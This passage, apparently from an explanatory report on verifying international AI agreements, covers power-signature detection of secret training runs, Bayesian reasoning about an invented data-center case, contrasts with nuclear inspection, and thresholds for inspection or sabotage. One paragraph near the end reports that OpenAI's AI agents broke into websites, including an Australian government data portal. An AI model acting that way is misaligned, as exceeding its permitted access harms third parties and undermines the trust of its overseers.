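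Baker and colleagues suggest six "largely independent" ways of checking compliance: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. Many of the technical tools don't exist yet. The methods that depend on people are less independent than they look, because a staff loyal or frightened enough to lie to interviewers will probably not produce whistleblowers either. An analyst should not multiply three separate likelihood ratios for silence from the same group of people.

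### Recognizing training by its power use

Inspectors who have found a data center still have to work out what it is being used for. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Power use doesn't follow this steady rhythm when chips are answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for the rhythm that needs only a power meter outside the operator's control.

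On simulated power data, the detector recognized at least 96% of large training runs from five minutes of readings, if the operator did not try to hide them. It raised a false alarm in 1% of cases where the site was running a model for users instead. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 96, much higher than for any single sign at the pesticide plant.

Even so, most alarms could be false. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Suppose all of them declare that they only run existing models, two are secretly training new ones, and inspectors take one five-minute reading at each site.

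| Data centers checked | Secret training sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 37% |
| 800 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 19% |
| 1,325 | 1.9 | 13.2 | 13% |

The number of innocent sites affects the result more than the detector's ability to catch violators does. At 800 sites, even a detector that never missed a violator would raise the result only from 19% to 20%.

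Meters left running at an innocent site would take 288 five-minute readings a day and raise about three false alarms. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the readings into one verdict per site and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Their test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. With a day of readings, it caught at least 87% of the simulated runs that operators had tried to hide. If inspectors checked 800 sites, two of them hiding training runs, an 87% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would lead them to expect 1.7 correct flags and 0.8 false alarms. About 69% of flagged sites would then be training.

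Real data centers will probably produce more false alarms than the simulation did. The researchers based the training data on published measurements, but they devised their own data for innocent sites and have not compared it with data from a real facility. They acknowledge that some lawful work, such as processing large batches of documents or running some scientific programs, repeats in a similar rhythm.

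A site that does such work every day would set off the detector every day. Repeating the test would add almost nothing, because the same innocent work would cause every alarm. Inspectors would need a different kind of check, such as comparing the site's job records with its power use. If this check were independent of the first and had the same error rates as a single five-minute reading, it would reduce false alarms across the 800 sites from eight per survey to fewer than one per ten surveys, and would still catch an average of 1.8 of the two violators.

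Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that inspectors would probably struggle to classify a hostile state's computing from power use alone. They thought it might be feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while and record what each kind of work looks like on that site's own chips. These records would also let inspectors measure a false-alarm rate on real equipment.

The detector also can't distinguish permitted training from prohibited training. If an agreement allows small training runs, a site may have a lawful reason for the rhythm.

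### One invented program, three purposes

Suppose an agreement bans large training runs and research on better general models, but lets companies and armies run existing models and adapt them with small amounts of training. A state-backed company has declared a data center with 10,000 chips, which it says serves commercial customers. Five signs make foreign analysts doubt this.

For each possible purpose, the table gives an invented probability of seeing each sign, rather than the pluses and minuses of analysis of competing hypotheses, which leave out base rates.

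| Sign | Commercial model | Permitted military use | Prohibited development |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips can train models as well as run them | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| The company has a contract with the armed forces | 20% | 95% | 60% |
| Experts in training methods join and stop publishing | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| A day of power readings indicates training | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| The company won't show inspectors its job records | 15% | 60% | 80% |
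| All five, if independent | 0.05% | 1.5% | 31% |

The chips are very weak evidence because most companies and armies would buy the same general-purpose ones. A prohibited project is slightly more likely to need them, since it can't use chips that only run existing models.

The military contract mainly helps to rule out a purely commercial purpose. Nearly all military projects would involve a contract, while the 20% for commercial projects reflects that some companies sell ordinary services to an army. For a prohibited project, 60% is reasonable because a state might give the work to its army but could also keep it inside a company.

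The experts' silence is harder to score. Commercial companies hire such experts to improve permitted small models and often keep their methods secret. A military customer mostly needs engineers who can adapt an existing model, so it gets 30%. A prohibited project can hardly do without experts, but it might find them abroad or have them keep publishing on other subjects.

The power readings separate the purposes best. The 5% for a commercial site is far above the 0.1% that Kimpson and colleagues aimed for, because their simulation may have missed some lawful work. The 10% for military use also allows for an army that occasionally adapts its model with extra training. The 85% is close to the test's detection rate when an operator tries to hide.

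Most companies would show inspectors their records, perhaps reluctantly, because they could lose their license if they refused. An army would often refuse because it wants to protect its operations. Prohibited projects have the most to hide, but some would hand over false records rather than draw attention by refusing.

Suppose analysts initially assign a 70% probability to a commercial purpose, 25% to permitted military use and 5% to prohibited development. The five signs raise the probability of prohibited development to 79%. Without the power readings, it would be 28%, and permitted military use would be most likely, at 60%.

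The 79% depends heavily on one cell. If this army routinely adapts its models, the chance that a military site would show signs of training might be 60% instead of 10%, and the probability of prohibited development would fall to 40%. Analysts who haven't checked how armies normally use AI models would repeat the mistake of the US Army center that judged Iraq's tubes without looking up the rocket.

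The signs are not fully independent either. A single military secrecy rule could explain both why the experts stopped publishing and why the company withheld its records. If 90% of military projects with silent experts also refused inspectors, instead of 60%, the 79% would fall to 72%.

### Signs that would settle the purpose

Analysts could learn much more from signs that a permitted program would rarely show. The verification papers suggest several, but checking for most of them requires access to the site, the model or the staff.

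| Sign | Why a permitted program would rarely show it | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time that no declared job accounts for | A lawful operator can usually explain how it used its chips | Inspectors with job records and their own sensors |
| New training methods in the code | Permitted training would use approved methods | Reviewers with access to the code |
| A model much better than its declared training explains | Running or lightly adapting a model seldom improves it that much | Testers with access to the model, or anyone if the company publishes it |
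| Staff describing a prohibited goal | Few people would invent one at a lawful site | Informants, interviewers and intelligence agencies |

Each of these could have a high likelihood ratio. If unexplained computing time is ten times as likely under prohibited development as under a permitted purpose, finding it would raise the 40% probability in the example to 87%.

Evidence from satellites, chip sales and electricity bills is easier to collect from abroad, but it mostly shows that a large data center exists, not what it is for. Similarly, satellite images alone did not show what the building at Al Kibar was for.

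Inspectors can't yet collect some of the better evidence. To check a company's records of its computing jobs, they might rerun some of the jobs on computers that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

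### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear analysts have a record, though a disputed one, of how many capable states have sought weapons. There is no comparable record for prohibited AI programs, because no agreement has been in force for states to break. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if governments made it a crime, but calls this speculative, and the figure doesn't show how many states would run a secret project. In the invented case, a starting probability of 5% gives a final probability of 79%, while 1% gives 41% and 20% gives 95%. An analyst should publish the whole range, because there is no record to narrow it.

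AI programs also lack a physical trace as distinctive as bomb material. Inspectors found processed uranium at Al Kibar after Syria had buried the reactor, and 18 years later they found the fuel rods. A forbidden training run leaves the operator with a data file, and the chips can go back to lawful work. Researchers did find traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but only because the developers had published the models, and the traces don't show a run's size or purpose.

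AI technology also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Bomb makers need about as much enriched uranium now as they did decades ago, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four, by which time satellites could no longer distinguish the building. The transformer design behind today's language models alone provided about two years' worth of such progress, and inspectors might get little warning of the next such advance. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to ban some research as well as large training runs.

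Slow methods of gathering evidence may therefore produce it too late. US agencies identified Syria's reactor about six years after the first signs of the country's nuclear contacts, but a group with 1,000 chips could pass the proposed limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days.

The comparison is still useful in some ways. New AI chips depend on even fewer companies than most nuclear equipment did, so a state would find it hard to make them in secret. Arms control methods such as declarations, inspections and interviews also apply to data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could probably control new chips and monitor known sites even if a violation came to require less computing, but they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first.

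### Thresholds for acting on suspicion

Agencies will often have to act on findings like the 19% for a flagged data center. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could respond to ambiguous evidence by asking for an explanation, investigating the site more closely, and then demanding more intrusive access. In extreme cases, inspectors could ask the state to switch off some or all of its AI data centers while they investigate.

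The earlier responses have low thresholds because they do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. At a 19% probability of a violation, investigating is better than doing nothing if missing a violation is more than about four times as bad as investigating an innocent site. If both violators in the 800-site example were among the ten flagged sites, thorough investigations of all ten would expose them, while sanctioning all ten would punish eight innocent operators.

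Switching off the computers requires much stronger evidence because a false alarm could make a company lose its customers and its place in the market. When OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety work, it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, Anews reports. If every company followed the same rule, each would lose less by accepting a pause. A shutdown would also stop only violations on computers that inspectors know about.

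Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, which would discourage a state from committing a series of small, ambiguous violations. If a state has three independent incidents and each is 30% likely to be a real violation, the probability that at least one is real is 66%, but a government that judged each incident separately against a 50% threshold would not act on any of them.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the more drastic proposal that states deter rivals' dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The idea has some appeal because sabotaging a data center could do much less harm than a war, and the largest projects use so many chips that a rival would probably know where they are. If the threat is believable, a state might never have to carry it out.

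One objection is that the evidence may not support the judgments states would need to make. Before sabotaging a project, a state would have to conclude that the project's purpose was dangerous, that it was close enough to success to justify acting now, that sabotage would cause a long delay, and that the rival would not retaliate with something worse. As with the four conditions behind the strike on Al-Shifa, if each judgment has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all four are right is only 41%. Knowing where a data center is might help a state judge how long sabotage would delay the project, but it doesn't help with the other three judgments.

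The threshold for sabotage depends most on how long it would delay the project. Suppose that sabotage does the same harm whether or not the project is dangerous, and that a successful dangerous project would do 100 times as much. If sabotage would prevent half of the project's harm, the threshold is 2%, and a government would attack all ten flagged data centers, including the eight innocent ones. If the rival could rebuild quickly and sabotage prevented only a fiftieth of the harm, the threshold would be 50%, far above the 19% chance that a flagged site is dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, which would make the threshold very low. But the same reasoning could justify attacking almost any large data center, as the one percent rule would.

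A state can also wait longer for better evidence if its rival is further behind. Trump said in September that the United States led China by at least a year. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Someone who accepts Trump's estimate would think they had more time to ask for inspections before considering sabotage.

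Governments might also mistake an accident for sabotage. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warned that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it was unclear how either could assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. If the two governments had already threatened to sabotage each other's data centers, each would have more reason to suspect an attack. A hotline could help if they had already agreed on what counts as an incident.

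A state that sabotages an AI program could also lose its best evidence about that program. The signs that best distinguish lawful from prohibited AI programs come from inspectors, job records and staff inside the site. A government that expects an attack after an ambiguous finding has good reason to refuse inspectors, as Iran has done since the strikes on its nuclear sites.
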